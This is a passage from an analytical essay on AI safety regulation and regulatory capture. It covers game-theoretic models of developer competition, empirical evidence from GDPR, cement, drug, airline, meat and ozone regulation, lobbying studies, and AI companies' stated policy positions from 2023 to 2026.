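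The model has one finish line and one winner, and it includes no customers, courts or regulators. Askell and colleagues point out that AI development may instead be a perpetual race to stay ahead. They also acknowledge that moving first may not be an advantage, because later entrants can learn from the leader's research and from the market's response. If it isn't, companies have little reason to give up safety for speed.

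### How developers might cooperate without a law

Askell and colleagues list five conditions that make companies more likely to develop AI responsibly in the expectation that others will too:

- The companies trust one another.
- They gain a lot if all of them cooperate.
- A company that cooperates alone loses little.
- A company that cheats on the others gains little.
- All of them lose a lot if nobody cooperates.

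In the two-developer game, trust alone would not lead either developer to test. Even a developer certain that its competitor would test would skip testing, because skipping would earn it 14 instead of 10. But if skipping alone earned 9, perhaps because some customers refused to buy untested models, each developer would want to test as long as the other did. It would still want to skip if the other skipped, because skipping would earn it 7 and testing only 4.

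The outcome now depends on whether each developer trusts the other to test. A developer should test if it thinks its competitor is more than 75% likely to do so. That threshold drops to 50% if any one of three payoffs changes by 2 in favor of cooperation: both earn 12 when both test, a developer that tests alone earns 6, or both earn 5 when both skip. In a game like this, outside evaluators who could confirm that each developer was testing might be enough to get both to test, without any penalty.

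Repetition can also help, even with the original payoffs. Suppose each developer tests until the other skips, then skips in every later round. A developer that skips first gains 4 immediately and loses 3 in every round afterward. It does better to keep testing if it values next round's profit at 57% or more of this round's. If its competitor needs two rounds to notice the skipping, the figure rises to about 76%.

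Such restraint is fragile when a company thinks one release could decide the contest. Askell and colleagues note that very rapid progress would make AI development more like a game played once, giving companies less reason to cooperate.

### When a weak rule lowers safety

A rule's effect also depends on which companies in the supply chain it binds. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models two companies, a generalist that builds a general-purpose AI system and a specialist that adapts it for a particular use such as medical screening. A regulator first sets a minimum level of safety for one or both. The companies then agree how to split the revenue, the generalist invests in safety, and the specialist decides how much more to add. If either company withdraws, both earn nothing.

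In the simplest version, the generalist brings safety to β₀ and the specialist raises it to β₁. Revenue is proportional to the final safety level, and the generalist receives a share δ of it:

Generalist's profit = δ × r × β₁ − c₀ × β₀²

Specialist's profit = (1 − δ) × r × β₁ − c₁ × (β₁ − β₀)²

The squares mean that each further improvement costs more than the last, so it is cheaper for two companies to share the work than for one to do it all. If r, c₀ and c₁ are all 1 and the companies split revenue equally, the formulas give these results:

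| Rule | Generalist's safety level | Final safety level | Generalist's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Minimum of 0.49 for the specialist only | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| Minimum of 0.5 for the generalist and 1 for the specialist | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

With no rule, the generalist does half the safety work because the specialist will add only 0.25 to whatever it receives. Even though the product was already safer than 0.49, setting that as a minimum for the specialist lets the generalist stop investing, because the law will make the specialist do all the work. With these numbers, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 has this effect, and one just above 0.375 reduces safety by about a quarter. Laufer and colleagues prove that in this version of the model, there is always some weak rule for the specialist that reduces safety,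 as long as both companies receive part of the revenue.

The weak rule also eliminates nearly all of the specialist's profit and raises the generalist's by about 30%. A large AI developer could therefore gain from a law that regulated only the businesses building on its models. This differs from raising rivals' costs because the company that loses profit is a customer.

The combined rule doubles safety and increases both profits by a third. The companies could not achieve this through promises alone. If the generalist invested 0.5 voluntarily, the specialist would stop at 0.75 and earn about 0.313, leaving the generalist with 0.125. The generalist expects this and so invests less. A rule that binds both companies makes the promise credible, and Laufer and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why some companies openly ask for regulation.

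This evidence supports the defenders only indirectly. The two companies in the model are a supplier and its customer, and neither competes with another developer. The model also assumes that safer products earn more revenue. A precaution against a disaster that would mostly hurt third parties might bring in no revenue, in which case a company would lose money by complying with a rule that required it.

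### How much safety profit supplies

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) adds competition among the companies that use an AI model. One provider sells access to several firms, such as travel agencies that want a chatbot for customers. The provider invests in safety and negotiates fees with each firm. The firms then invest in safety themselves and compete for sales. Accidents such as bad legal advice cost a firm money through fines or a damaged reputation. More safety training makes accidents rarer, with diminishing returns.

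In this model, companies invest in safety without a mandate. They invest more when accidents are expensive and when the market is large, and less when training data costs more. The provider has a reason to invest even if it never pays for an accident, because it can charge higher fees for a safer model.

Competition here leads the firms to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit, whereas in the helmet example it reduces protection. A firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes sales from its competitors, so much of its gain is their loss. Under Tsoy's formulas, with five firms selling moderately similar products, each firm's preferred safety investment can be about 1.5 times what the industry would choose jointly.

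Total safety investment can fall as a market grows from a few firms to several, then rise again when there are many. Additional firms reduce each firm's profit, and with it the return on its own safety spending. But they also give the provider more customers who benefit from a safer model, so the provider tends to invest more.

The provider may still invest less than the industry as a whole would like, because its customers keep part of the benefit. Together, the customers would be willing to pay for more, but each negotiates its own fee and no one arranges a joint payment. Tsoy finds that a legal minimum can correct this, but one that is too strict could make firms give up the technology or drive the provider out of the market.

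If the law moves existing liability from the firms to the provider, the provider raises its fees and safety does not change. New liability increases safety if better training can prevent most accidents. If it can't, the liability mainly reduces profits, and investment may fall.

Tsoy explicitly leaves out catastrophic risks. His results concern frequent, smaller errors that firms pay for, whereas the strongest case for frontier safety mandates concerns rare disasters. His model also has only one provider, so it does not directly address whether Anthropic would lose business by testing for longer than OpenAI. In an appendix, Tsoy argues that having several providers would mainly change the fees, but he assumes that customers would find it hard to switch.

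### Is a mandate the only remedy?

In the two-developer game, testing becomes the better choice if a developer that skips it reliably loses more than 4, whether to a regulator, a court or its own customers. The game therefore does not support the claim, often made by defenders of mandates, that only a rule binding every competitor can remove the competitive penalty for safety.

Customers could reward careful companies if they could tell which models were safe and would pay more for them. They are most likely to pay for safety when they would suffer the harm themselves, and have much less reason to pay for tests of whether a model could help a stranger make a weapon. Askell and colleagues add that even the companies struggle to measure how safe their systems are, which makes it harder for buyers to identify the careful ones and reward them.

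Liability, which Sacks prefers, works only if victims can prove what caused their injury. It is also a weaker deterrent when a disaster would cost more than the company could pay, and even a rich company could find it cheaper to accept a tiny chance of bankruptcy than to delay every release.

Concern for its reputation deters a company from skipping precautions if outsiders would find out early and the company expects to need their trust later. Accidents are a poor way to find out which companies were careless when the first one could do irreversible harm.

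Recruitment could also outweigh the penalty, as Amodei's "Race to the Top" implies, if scarce researchers prefer careful employers and can see from the inside which ones are careful. If a developer that skips testing loses staff whose work is worth 5, the effect is the same as the penalty of 5 in the table. But researchers may also want to work wherever the most capable models are, which could reward the developer that skipped testing.

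Askell and colleagues note that drug companies also profit from speed but do not generally race to the bottom on safety. They think the most plausible explanation is that regulation, self-regulation, liability and customers together make unsafe products expensive. A mandate for AI might therefore need to supply only part of the penalty. It is needed most where the harm is rare and severe and falls on people who are not customers, because the other pressures are weakest there.

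### How much the answers depend on the assumed payoffs

Small changes in the numbers can reverse these conclusions. In the two-developer game, reducing the reward for skipping alone from 14 to 9 meant that trust could solve a problem that had needed a penalty. Laufer and colleagues found that weak rules could backfire, but Tsoy found no such effect. He attributes the difference to their simplified cost function and their lack of a direct model of bargaining or competition among downstream firms. Neither paper estimated the costs in its model from real AI companies' accounts.

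In *Both Eyes Open*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023) show how the case for regulation depends on the risk of disaster from skipping precautions and the speed gained by skipping them, both of which are uncertain. If the risk is very high, companies in their model take precautions without regulation. If it is low, companies skip precautions and are better off for it, so a rule that slows them down is over-regulation. In the "dilemma zone" between these levels of risk, companies race even though they would collectively do better to be safe.

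If skipping precautions doubles a company's speed and the prize for winning is large, the dilemma zone covers risks from 50% to about 83%. These figures are so high because the model counts only the companies' payoffs. If it also counted harm to everyone else, a much smaller risk would justify a rule. How much smaller depends on the size of that harm and on how much business a careful company actually loses, which can be learned only by observing real developers.

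## Evidence from other regulated industries

Economists have measured what happened to several markets after a government imposed a costly rule on them, but it is hard to estimate what would have happened without the rule. Ideally, researchers compare the regulated firms with similar firms that the rule doesn't cover, but an industry-wide rule leaves few of these. Many studies therefore compare a market before and after the rule, and other changes during the same period can distort the result.

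### When customers switch to the largest suppliers

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which limits how companies use personal data, took effect on 25 May 2018. It affected vendors that supply websites with advertising, visitor statistics and other services, because they handle visitors' data. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023), in *Privacy and Market Concentration*, found that a week after the GDPR took effect, websites used 15% fewer vendors and the vendor market had become more concentrated.

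Johnson and colleagues scanned more than 27,000 leading websites just before the deadline and 13 times afterwards, through a connection that appeared to be in France. The average number of vendors per site fell from 14.5 to 12.4, and sites tended to keep the large vendors. Sites that had used both Google's advertising platform and a competing vendor, then dropped one, kept Google's 98.9% of the time.

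The concentration index is the sum of each vendor's squared percentage share of the market, so a monopoly scores 10,000 and four equal firms score 2,500. The index rose from 146 to 171, or 17%, for all vendors together, and from 348 to 436 for advertising vendors. These are large increases from a low base. Concentration fell by 6% among vendors other than Google and Facebook, so the increase came from those two companies.

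Small vendors lost business here because websites stopped using them, which does not quite fit the theory of raising rivals' costs. Johnson and colleagues suggest that websites may have thought large vendors offered a better product or posed less legal risk. An AI safety law could have the same effect on a developer it exempts. A hospital worried about its own liability might choose a model from OpenAI over one from a start-up, even if the start-up had broken no rules and did not have to be audited.

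By the end of 2018, vendor use and overall concentration had returned to their earlier levels, although advertising, the largest category, was still about 6% more concentrated. The recovery may have happened because regulators issued no fines in this industry until the end of 2020, which could have led websites to decide that the risk was small. But vendor use had been growing by about 6% a year before the regulation, and that growth could have hidden a lasting effect.

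The study's main weakness is that it has no comparison group. The GDPR also covers foreign websites that target Europeans, and Johnson and colleagues had only one scan from before the deadline. The immediate effect is still convincing because three quarters of the drop came within days of the deadline, but the later recovery is much harder to interpret.

The GDPR's privacy benefit was also partly temporary. Websites shared data with fewer companies for a few months, then with about as many as before. Many contacted vendors before visitors had consented. On these measures, the GDPR briefly reduced both data sharing and competition.

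### Products that leave and products that never arrive

Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) reported a larger effect among mobile apps. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, they followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019 and concluded that the GDPR drove out about a third of the available apps and cut launches of new ones by 47%.

The apps that left accounted for about 3% of usage, so their loss mattered little to most people, but the decline in new apps mattered more. The number of new apps that reached 100,000 installations fell by 40%, almost as much as the number of new apps overall. This suggests that developers could not tell in advance which apps would succeed, and that the rule's costs deterred more than just the weak ones. Janßen and colleagues estimate that the loss of new apps would eventually reduce the benefit consumers get from the app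 market by 32%. That estimate attributes the whole decline in new apps to the GDPR and assumes that the missing apps would have been as good, on average, as the ones that appeared.

Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) objected that Google was clearing out its store at the same time. In December 2017 Google announced that apps would have to meet newer technical standards, and it then removed outdated ones on a larger scale than ever before. The store lost more than 116,000 apps on a single day, over a month before the GDPR took effect. Apple's store, which had removed old apps all along, lost only about a tenth of its apps after the regulation and had already been shrinking at a similar rate.

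This objection seriously weakens the claim about departures. Janßen and colleagues point out that apps asking for sensitive data were about twice as likely to leave within a quarter, but Google was also removing apps that collected such data without a privacy policy, so either cause could explain the departures. The Oxford critique weakens the finding on new apps less, because Janßen and colleagues report that arrivals also fell by about half in Apple's store, which Google's removals can't explain.

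The study also had no unaffected region to use as a comparison. About 42% of apps by EU developers left the market in the year after the GDPR, but so did between 38% and 50% of apps by developers in six countries outside the EU, including India and Japan. The regulation could have affected developers everywhere, or something else could have been driving apps out. The study's survey of 650 German developers provides more direct evidence. One in seven said they had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. The survey suggests that the effect was real but doesn't measure its size.

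Privacy improved somewhat. Before the GDPR, about half of new apps asked for at least one sensitive permission, such as access to location or contacts. Afterwards about 44% did, although part of this decline continued an earlier trend.

### When newcomers pay and established firms gain

Cement is the clearest example of a rule that made established firms richer. The 1990 Clean Air Act amendments required cement plants to obtain operating permits and new plants to pass additional environmental tests before opening. Ryan (2012), in *The Costs of Environmental Regulation in a Concentrated Industry*, estimated that the amendments made it considerably more expensive to enter the industry and reduced the total benefits to buyers and producers by at least $810 million.

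Ryan used data on American cement plants from 1980 to 1999. Fifteen plants opened in the years before the amendments and four in the years after. He built a model in which companies decide whether to enter, expand or leave, and used their actual decisions to estimate the cost of entry. The average cost of entry rose by 22%, from about $183 million to $223 million, while the costs of running and expanding a plant hardly changed.

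He then simulated a typical regional market with two established plants and two potential newcomers, once with the old entry costs and once with the new, higher ones. With the higher costs, four plants were active in 78 of 200 periods, down from 132. The price of cement rose by about 2%, buyers lost about $63 million, and the larger established plant gained about $33 million before paying for its own permit. The industry put the cost of permits at $5 million to $10 million, so that plant gained overall, although an estimate based only on permit costs would have shown a loss.

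In a second simulation, which started with no plants, producers lost money because they all had to pay the higher cost of entry. The rule therefore favoured existing firms, as one would expect from the three-firm example of a $20 million duty.

Ryan had no unregulated cement industry to compare with, so his result depends on his model's assumption that the amendments caused the change in entry. There is some reason to doubt this, because his estimate of average entry costs rose by about $40 million, while industry sources thought the additional tests would add $5 million to $10 million to the cost of a new plant. The difference could reflect delay and legal uncertainty, which are real costs of regulation, or other changes after 1990 that made companies reluctant to build.

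The amendments were slow to produce benefits. The Environmental Protection Agency took 12 years to issue final limits for the newly regulated pollutants, and Ryan knew of no company that had changed its production process because of the amendments by 2009, partly because the industry's trade association fought them in court. He did not count any benefit from cleaner air, although a market that produces less cement also pollutes less. Newcomers had to pay for the tests at once, more than a decade before established plants faced the limits meant to protect the public. An AI law could have the same problem if it required new developers to pass an audit before anyone had decided what level of danger was unacceptable.

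Drug regulation also hurt small firms more than large ones. In 1962, after the sedative thalidomide had caused severe birth defects, Congress required companies to prove that a new drug worked before selling it. *Regulation and Firm Size* (Thomas, 1990) compared American drug companies with British ones to separate the effect of American regulation from a worldwide slowdown in drug discovery. It found that research productivity collapsed at the smaller American companies but declined only modestly, if at all, at the large ones. The large companies also gained sales because they faced less competition, which more than made up for their losses in research.

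The foreign comparison group makes this design stronger than a simple before-and-after study. But the comparison is imperfect because Britain also tightened its drug rules in the 1960s and the two countries' industries differed in other ways.

Unlike the cement rule, the drug law soon began to do what Congress intended. The Food and Drug Administration reviewed about 3,400 products that had reached the market before 1962 and judged more than 1,000 of them ineffective. Whether this benefit outweighed the lost competition depends on how many useful drugs the smaller companies would have developed, which nobody can observe.

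### A burden that peaks in the middle

*The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States* (Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic, 2023) estimates how much employers across the American economy spent on staff who dealt with government rules, using records of jobs at individual workplaces from 2002 to 2014 and descriptions of the tasks in each job. This spending averaged 1.34% of the wage bill. The share rose with employer size up to about 500 employees and then fell, which differs from the usual claim by critics of AI safety mandates that compliance costs hurt the smallest firms most.

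A likely explanation is that very small businesses escape many rules, through formal exemptions or because inspectors rarely visit, while very large ones spread the cost of compliance over more output. Mid-sized businesses no longer qualify for the exemptions and have less output over which to spread the cost.

If AI regulation follows this pattern, the companies hurt most will be those that have just grown large enough for the law to cover them. A start-up with ten employees might owe nothing, and Google could easily afford to comply. This weakens the claim that small firms suffer most, but it strengthens the worry about entrenchment, because a growing mid-sized company is a more plausible challenger to the leaders than a tiny one. A revenue exemption protects such a company only until its revenue exceeds the limit.

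The study is a limited guide to AI. It does not compare firms before and after a particular rule, and it can't include businesses that compliance costs kept from opening. It counts only in-house staff, so it misses payments to outside lawyers and auditors, which may make up a larger share of a small firm's compliance budget. The number of employees is also a poor measure of an AI developer's size because so much of its spending goes to computing power.

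### Airlines, meat and the ozone layer

Historical cases isolate a rule's effect less well than a good statistical study does, but they cover longer periods and show what the leading companies wanted.

The Civil Aeronautics Board reduced competition among American airlines. According to Stephen Breyer's *Regulation and Its Reform* (1982), 79 companies applied to enter scheduled domestic service between 1950 and 1974, and the board approved none of them. The board had no authority over flights within a single state, so airlines that flew only inside California could set lower fares. Michael Levine's *Is Regulation Necessary?* (1965) found that a flight between Los Angeles and San Francisco cost less than half as much as one between Boston and Washington, a similar distance.

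Congress had wanted a stable airline network with reasonable fares, but the Civil Aeronautics Board kept the network stable while fares stayed high. The protected airlines did not earn especially high profits, because they competed by adding flights, which left many seats empty. Their advantage lasted until Congress opened the industry to newcomers in 1978. Nancy Rose's *Fear of Flying?* (1992) showed that the accident rate kept falling afterwards, so the limits on entry had not been what kept passengers safe. The Federal Aviation Administration was already responsible for safety by then, and it remained so after the board closed. A government can therefore enforce demanding safety standards without deciding how many companies a market needs.

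Meat inspection is a less clear case. Congress passed the Meat Inspection Act in 1906, after Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle* described filthy conditions in Chicago's meatpacking plants. In *The Triumph of Conservatism* (1963), the historian Gabriel Kolko argued that the large packers were "warm friends of regulation". Several European countries had restricted American meat, and a government stamp would reassure foreign buyers. But the packers fought parts of the bill. They got Congress to make taxpayers pay for the inspectors, and they defeated a proposal to print dates on cans.

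Although meat inspection hurt small firms, Gary Libecap (1992) traced the earlier inspection law of 1891 partly to local slaughterhouses, which were losing business to Chicago and claimed that its beef came from diseased cattle. The 1906 Act also covered only meat that crossed state or national borders, so a butcher who sold locally was exempt until Congress extended the system in 1967.

It is hard to say whether the 1906 Act reduced competition, because large packers already dominated the industry, thanks to refrigerated railway cars and big central plants. A handful of packers dominated it afterwards, and the Federal Trade Commission accused the five largest of collusion in 1919. The Act partly met its public goal. Inspectors removed visibly diseased carcasses, but they relied on sight, touch and smell, which cannot detect most dangerous bacteria. The government did not require plants to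 test for bacteria until 1996. An AI evaluator who works through a fixed checklist could miss a new danger in the same way, and the certificate could still reassure customers.

The Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty to protect the ozone layer, is the best historical example for those who defend industry-wide rules. DuPont made about a quarter of the world's chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), ozone-destroying chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans. It opposed regulation for years but came out in favour of international limits in 1986. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) argues that DuPont expected to profit from substitutes, which would sell for more than CFCs and which it was well placed to make. DuPont also had a defensive reason, because the United States had banned most CFC spray cans in 1978 and another US-only rule would have shifted business to foreign producers.

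The treaty achieved its purpose. Countries have eliminated almost all production of the chemicals it controls, and according to a 2022 scientific assessment for the United Nations, the ozone layer over most of the world is expected to recover to its 1980 level by about 2040.

The rule's effect on competition was mixed. Limits on production made CFCs scarce, so existing producers could charge more, and Congress introduced a tax in 1990 partly to recover some of that windfall. But other chemical companies competed with DuPont to sell substitutes, and many customers redesigned their products or switched to soap and water for cleaning electronics. DuPont's commercial motive therefore shows very little about whether the rule was good for the public.

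The treaty's members also agreed to stop buying CFCs from countries that had not joined, which made it costly for those countries to stay out and benefit from the members' restraint. A purely national AI law has no such provision unless legislators add one.

### How far the evidence applies to frontier AI

Frontier AI, like a regional cement market, has few competitors. The typical cement market in Ryan's data had four, so losing one could noticeably raise prices, whereas losing one advertising vendor out of 165 would hardly matter. But cement is so heavy that most buyers can use only plants within about 200 miles. A business can buy access to an AI model from almost anywhere, so the leaders would have less power to raise prices after a competitor left.

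A more important difference is how much it costs to enter the market before regulation adds to the bill. Suppose a new frontier developer has to raise $2 billion. A compliance duty costing $20 million would add 1% to that, and it would have to cost $440 million to match the 22% increase that Ryan estimated for cement. A safety audit is unlikely to cost nearly that much, but a year's wait for approval might. The evidence from cement is therefore a stronger reason to worry about approval systems than about reporting duties.

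App developers are a better guide to what could happen to companies that adapt existing models, because both can enter the market cheaply and neither can easily predict which product will succeed. If a safety mandate covered these companies, the number of new products might fall sharply even if the rule barely affected frontier developers. But the GDPR applied to companies of every size, so the app study is weak evidence about AI laws that use high revenue thresholds to exempt small developers. For those developers, the bigger danger may be losing customers to well-known companies, as small web vendors did.

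Most of these studies measure what a rule costs buyers and sellers, which is only part of what matters when a product can also harm other people. Ryan's loss of $810 million would not be worthwhile if the air got no cleaner. A safety mandate that did the same damage to competition in AI would be worthwhile if it reduced the chance of a $100 billion disaster by more than 0.81 percentage points. The ozone treaty is the closest parallel, since people who never bought a spray can also needed protection from CFCs. But scientists could measure the ozone layer, and governments could count the tonnes of CFCs produced by a few factories. Nobody can yet measure the risk of an AI catastrophe that precisely, so a government could impose an expensive AI rule and not know for years whether it had reduced the risk.

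AI also changes much faster than cement or aviation. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, proposes adapting bank regulation to frontier AI. Banking rules follow cycles that last years, but he would recalibrate safety requirements over weeks to a few quarters. He would also scale them to a developer's capabilities and reach, so that small and open-source projects avoided heavy compliance costs. The design still needs testing, but it accounts for the risk that a fixed rule could soon cover the wrong companies.

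Rapid change makes it harder to predict how long any advantage would last. In the web vendor market, most of the measured increase in concentration disappeared within about six months. The airlines kept their protection for 40 years because the board could refuse newcomers, however good or cheap their service was. If an AI law only adds a moderate cost, a company with a better model or a cheaper way to train one can still enter the market. If the law lets a regulator reject a developer whose model is as safe as those already on sale, technical progress will not help that developer until the law changes.

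## Lobbying records, interviews and public positions in AI policy

If large firms gain from costly rules, as established cement makers did, they should ask for such rules more often than small firms. This can be tested in the United States, where companies that lobby the federal government have to report what they lobbied about. In *Lobbying for Regulations*, Macedoni and Weinberger (2024) used reports from 1999 to 2020 to work out which companies wanted stricter rules.

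One case in a ProMarket article is the 2009 law that let the Food and Drug Administration regulate tobacco. Philip Morris, which makes Marlboro and dominated the market, supported the bill, while its smaller competitors R.J. Reynolds and Lorillard opposed it. Critics called it the "Marlboro Monopoly Act" because every company would have to pay for the same kinds of testing and reporting.

### Sorting lobbying reports into support and opposition

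Companies describe their lobbying in their own words, so searching their reports for "support" or "oppose" often gets the position wrong. One company reported its support for a resolution that rejected the Environmental Protection Agency's findings on greenhouse gases, which meant it was lobbying against regulation. Other reports contain the word "opposition" only because it appears in the title of a bill.

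Macedoni and Weinberger narrowed about 2.3 million reports to 127,850 by keeping those that covered any of 12 regulatory subjects, such as environmental law and food safety, and came from companies in a database of corporate accounts. They then read 3,086 themselves, all containing words such as "support" or "against". In 1,434 the company wanted stricter rules or opposed weakening existing ones, in 387 it took the opposite side, and in 1,265 its position was unclear. The first group made up 79% of the reports with a clear position.

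They then trained two statistical models on 70% of the reports they had read and tested them on the rest, which the models classified correctly 81% and 86% of the time. Across all 127,850 reports, the first model classified 33,203 as favouring stricter rules and 1,086 as opposing them, so 97% of the reports it classified as taking a side were in favour.

The jump from 79% to 97% is a reason for caution. Only one in eight of the hand-read reports opposed stricter rules, so a model could miss many of the opposing reports and still score well. *Companies don't always oppose regulation*, from the finance newsletter klementoninvesting, puts the share in favour at about two thirds. All three figures are majorities, but the first model could not identify a position in nearly three quarters of the reports. Companies may also be more willing to support a popular rule in writing than to oppose it.

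### How much size matters

The 2024 draft compared companies in the same sector and year and allowed for differences between subjects. Larger companies were only slightly more likely to favour stricter rules. In the main estimate, a company with 100 times the sales of another was about 0.6 percentage points more likely to favour them. Ten extra percentage points of market share was associated with a larger increase, of 1.6 to 2.4 points.

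Macedoni and Weinberger's 2026 revision of *Lobbying for Regulations* narrows the sample to just over 20,000 reports that mention specific regulatory costs, and it finds a much larger effect. In their ProMarket summary, they say that moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of sales raises the likelihood of support by 12 points among companies with the same amount of physical capital. Large companies are more supportive in both versions, but the size of the gap differs so much that neither figure should be applied to AI.

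The pattern is stronger in concentrated industries, where losing one competitor helps the others more, and weaker where companies sell similar products. Companies with a lot of physical capital or debt are more likely to oppose new rules, probably because they find it harder to adapt. These findings suggest that leading frontier AI developers should be more supportive of new rules because there are few of them and their most valuable assets are intangible, but less supportive because their models are fairly close substitutes and some of them have spent heavily on data centres.

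Macedoni and Weinberger also used lobbying budgets, research spending and ratings of social responsibility to test whether large companies support rules in order to influence the details, advertise their quality or improve their reputation. The link between company size and support for rules remained. However, as defenders of mandates argue, a large company that already takes an expensive precaution would also want a law that makes its competitors take it, and this would lead to much the same lobbying.

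The data end in 2020 and contain neither OpenAI nor Anthropic. In the 2024 draft, Macedoni and Weinberger also left out any company that lobbied both for and against stricter rules on the same subject in the same year. AI companies do this often, by endorsing a bill in principle and asking legislators to remove parts of it. The wording of those parts can decide who benefits. Dickinson's example is California's 2018 privacy law. An early draft defined personal information so broadly that it threatened many small advertising companies, while the dominant platforms could still argue that their practices fell outside the definition.

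### What policy experts feared

Wei, Ezell and colleagues held 17 interviews for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* in January and February 2024, speaking with congressional staff, academics and experts at research and advocacy groups. They did not approach anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose AI. They showed interviewees a list of ways an industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI.

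| Channel of influence | What it involves | Interviews naming it |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steering which problems and remedies officials discuss | 15 of 17 |
| Advocacy | Lobbying, private meetings and social events | 13 |
| Academic capture | Funding research or controlling the computing power it needs | 10 |
| Information management | Withholding facts or releasing only favourable ones | 9 |
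| Status | Officials' deference to technical experts and famous executives | 7 |
| Media capture | Influence over news coverage | 7 |

Most of the experts worried about weakening capture, meaning rules that were too lax or no rules at all. Only three discussed companies using AI policy to gain an advantage over competitors, and two of them doubted it was happening. One reasoned that developers had not yet turned their products into successful businesses, so they had little to protect. That reason no longer holds, since OpenAI and Anthropic now earn billions of dollars a year. The other thought regulatory barriers were irrelevant when a single training run could cost a billion dollars. This is still a reasonable point about new frontier developers, but it does not apply to companies that adapt existing models.

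A former congressional staffer said that large companies may want the law to require what they already do, a motive Karpf later attributed to Anthropic.

Wei and colleagues count something as capture only if industry influence produces a policy that harms the public, so lobbying alone doesn't qualify. Most of their experts did not think American AI policy had reached that point. The sample is small, and they recruited some of the experts through people they knew. The study is most useful as a record of what informed observers feared before any American frontier AI law existed.

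Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs, went to work with Mistral, a Paris start-up challenging the leading developers, and lobbied for a provision in the European Union's AI Act that would have exempted the company. Small firms can therefore also seek to weaken regulation through capture, and an exemption for smaller developers may reflect their lobbying as well as legislators' concern for competition.

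### What news reports describe

In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) listed 27 mechanisms of capture, drawn from earlier research and expert discussions, and found 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. The most common categories were attempts to shape public debate and knowledge, and getting around existing law, such as by disregarding privacy or copyright rules. The most common justification, that regulation stifles innovation, appeared in 16 articles, followed by complaints about red tape in 15.

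These are mostly signs of weakening capture, but Birhane and colleagues do not claim that the behaviour changed any rule. Their list is also very broad, including "playing victim", which means complaining publicly that rules are unfair, and exaggerating what a technology can do. Companies routinely do both, whether or not a regulator listens.

The results depend heavily on which articles the team read. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the 25 articles that researchers had collected because they concerned the subject, but in only 3% of the 75 Reuters articles found through a systematic search. Two people labelled each article separately. At first they chose exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 of the 100 articles, and for 35 they had none in common. They settled the differences by discussion, which does not show that another team would choose the same labels. The Reuters articles also date from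 October 2023 to March 2025, before several of the companies began asking for binding rules.

Thomas Metcalf's *AI Safety and Regulatory Capture* (*AI & Society*, 2025) makes a philosophical argument and contains no new data. According to Longterm Wiki, Metcalf fears that powerful organisations will exploit safety rules for economic or political advantage, and he sets out the injustices that could follow. Dickinson reports that Metcalf thinks AI is prone to capture because it changes quickly, companies know far more than regulators, and a few organisations hold most of the resources.

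Metcalf worries mainly about capture that entrenches the leading developers. But a regulator that understands less than the company it oversees could approve a lax test as easily as one that shuts out a competitor, so his reasons also apply to capture that weakens the rules. They support scrutinizing each rule, but they don't show how often capture will happen.

### A growing lobby

The advocacy group Public Citizen counted 120% more AI lobbyists in 2023 than in 2022, with industry employing 85% of them, as cited by Wei and colleagues. By February 2026, one federal lobbyist in four worked on AI, according to the group's figures reported in Sludge's *AI Boom on K Street* (2026).

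These counts measure lobbying on AI in general. Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* includes anyone whose disclosure mentioned artificial intelligence, autonomous vehicles or data centres, so it counts a lobbyist seeking a power connection for a data centre as well as one working on a safety bill. The figures don't show what anyone asked for, and public statements about particular bills are more informative about that.

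### Positions from 2023 to 2026

| Date | Who | Position |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Sam Altman, OpenAI | Asks the Senate for an agency to license the most capable models |
| July 2024 | Anthropic | Offers to support California's SB 1047 if legislators amend it |
| August 2024 | Google, Meta, OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz | All on record against SB 1047 |
| August 2024 | Anthropic; Elon Musk of xAI | Anthropic says the amended bill's benefits probably outweigh its costs; Musk supports it |
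| May 2025 | Altman | Tells the Senate that requiring approval before release would be disastrous for America's lead |
| September 2025 | Anthropic | Endorses California's SB 53 |
| June 2026 | Anthropic | Proposes compulsory tests and a power to block release |
| July 2026 | Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | Proposes a standards body for frontier AI |
| 9 September 2026 | OpenAI | Calls for mandatory national safety rules |
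| September and November 2026 | Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Publishes two essays on pacing, the second outlining federal legislation |

Altman's proposal at a 2023 hearing is the usual evidence that leading developers want to shut out competitors, but he also said there that regulation should not slow down smaller start-ups or open-source projects. Vipra and Korinek note that he worried other developers would not adopt OpenAI's safety standards unless the law required them to. That concern fits both the argument that safety puts a developer at a competitive disadvantage without a mandate and the argument that a mandate would favor OpenAI because complying would cost it less than its rivals.

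In Europe, by contrast, OpenAI lobbied for lighter rules. In June 2023, Time magazine published documents showing that the company had asked European officials not to treat its general-purpose models as high-risk systems, a classification that would have brought stricter duties. Vipra and Korinek report that Google and Microsoft wanted the duties to fall on businesses that build on general-purpose models, not on the companies that make them. In Laufer and colleagues' model, a weak rule on those businesses lowers safety and raises the model maker's profit, so the same request could produce both forms of capture.

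Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, recommended the General Data Protection Regulation as a template for AI regulation. Johnson and colleagues found that Google's market share rose at first when that law took effect in 2018. This doesn't show that Pichai recommended the law for that reason, since Google had also spent years learning to comply with it and may have preferred a familiar rule to an unknown one.

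### Two bills in California

SB 1047 was the first serious American attempt to regulate frontier models, and it applied only to models that were very expensive to train. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, though they would have had reason to support it if they mainly wanted barriers against small competitors. OpenAI argued that Congress should set the rules. Meta argued that developers would stop publishing open-weight models if they were held responsible for how other people used them.

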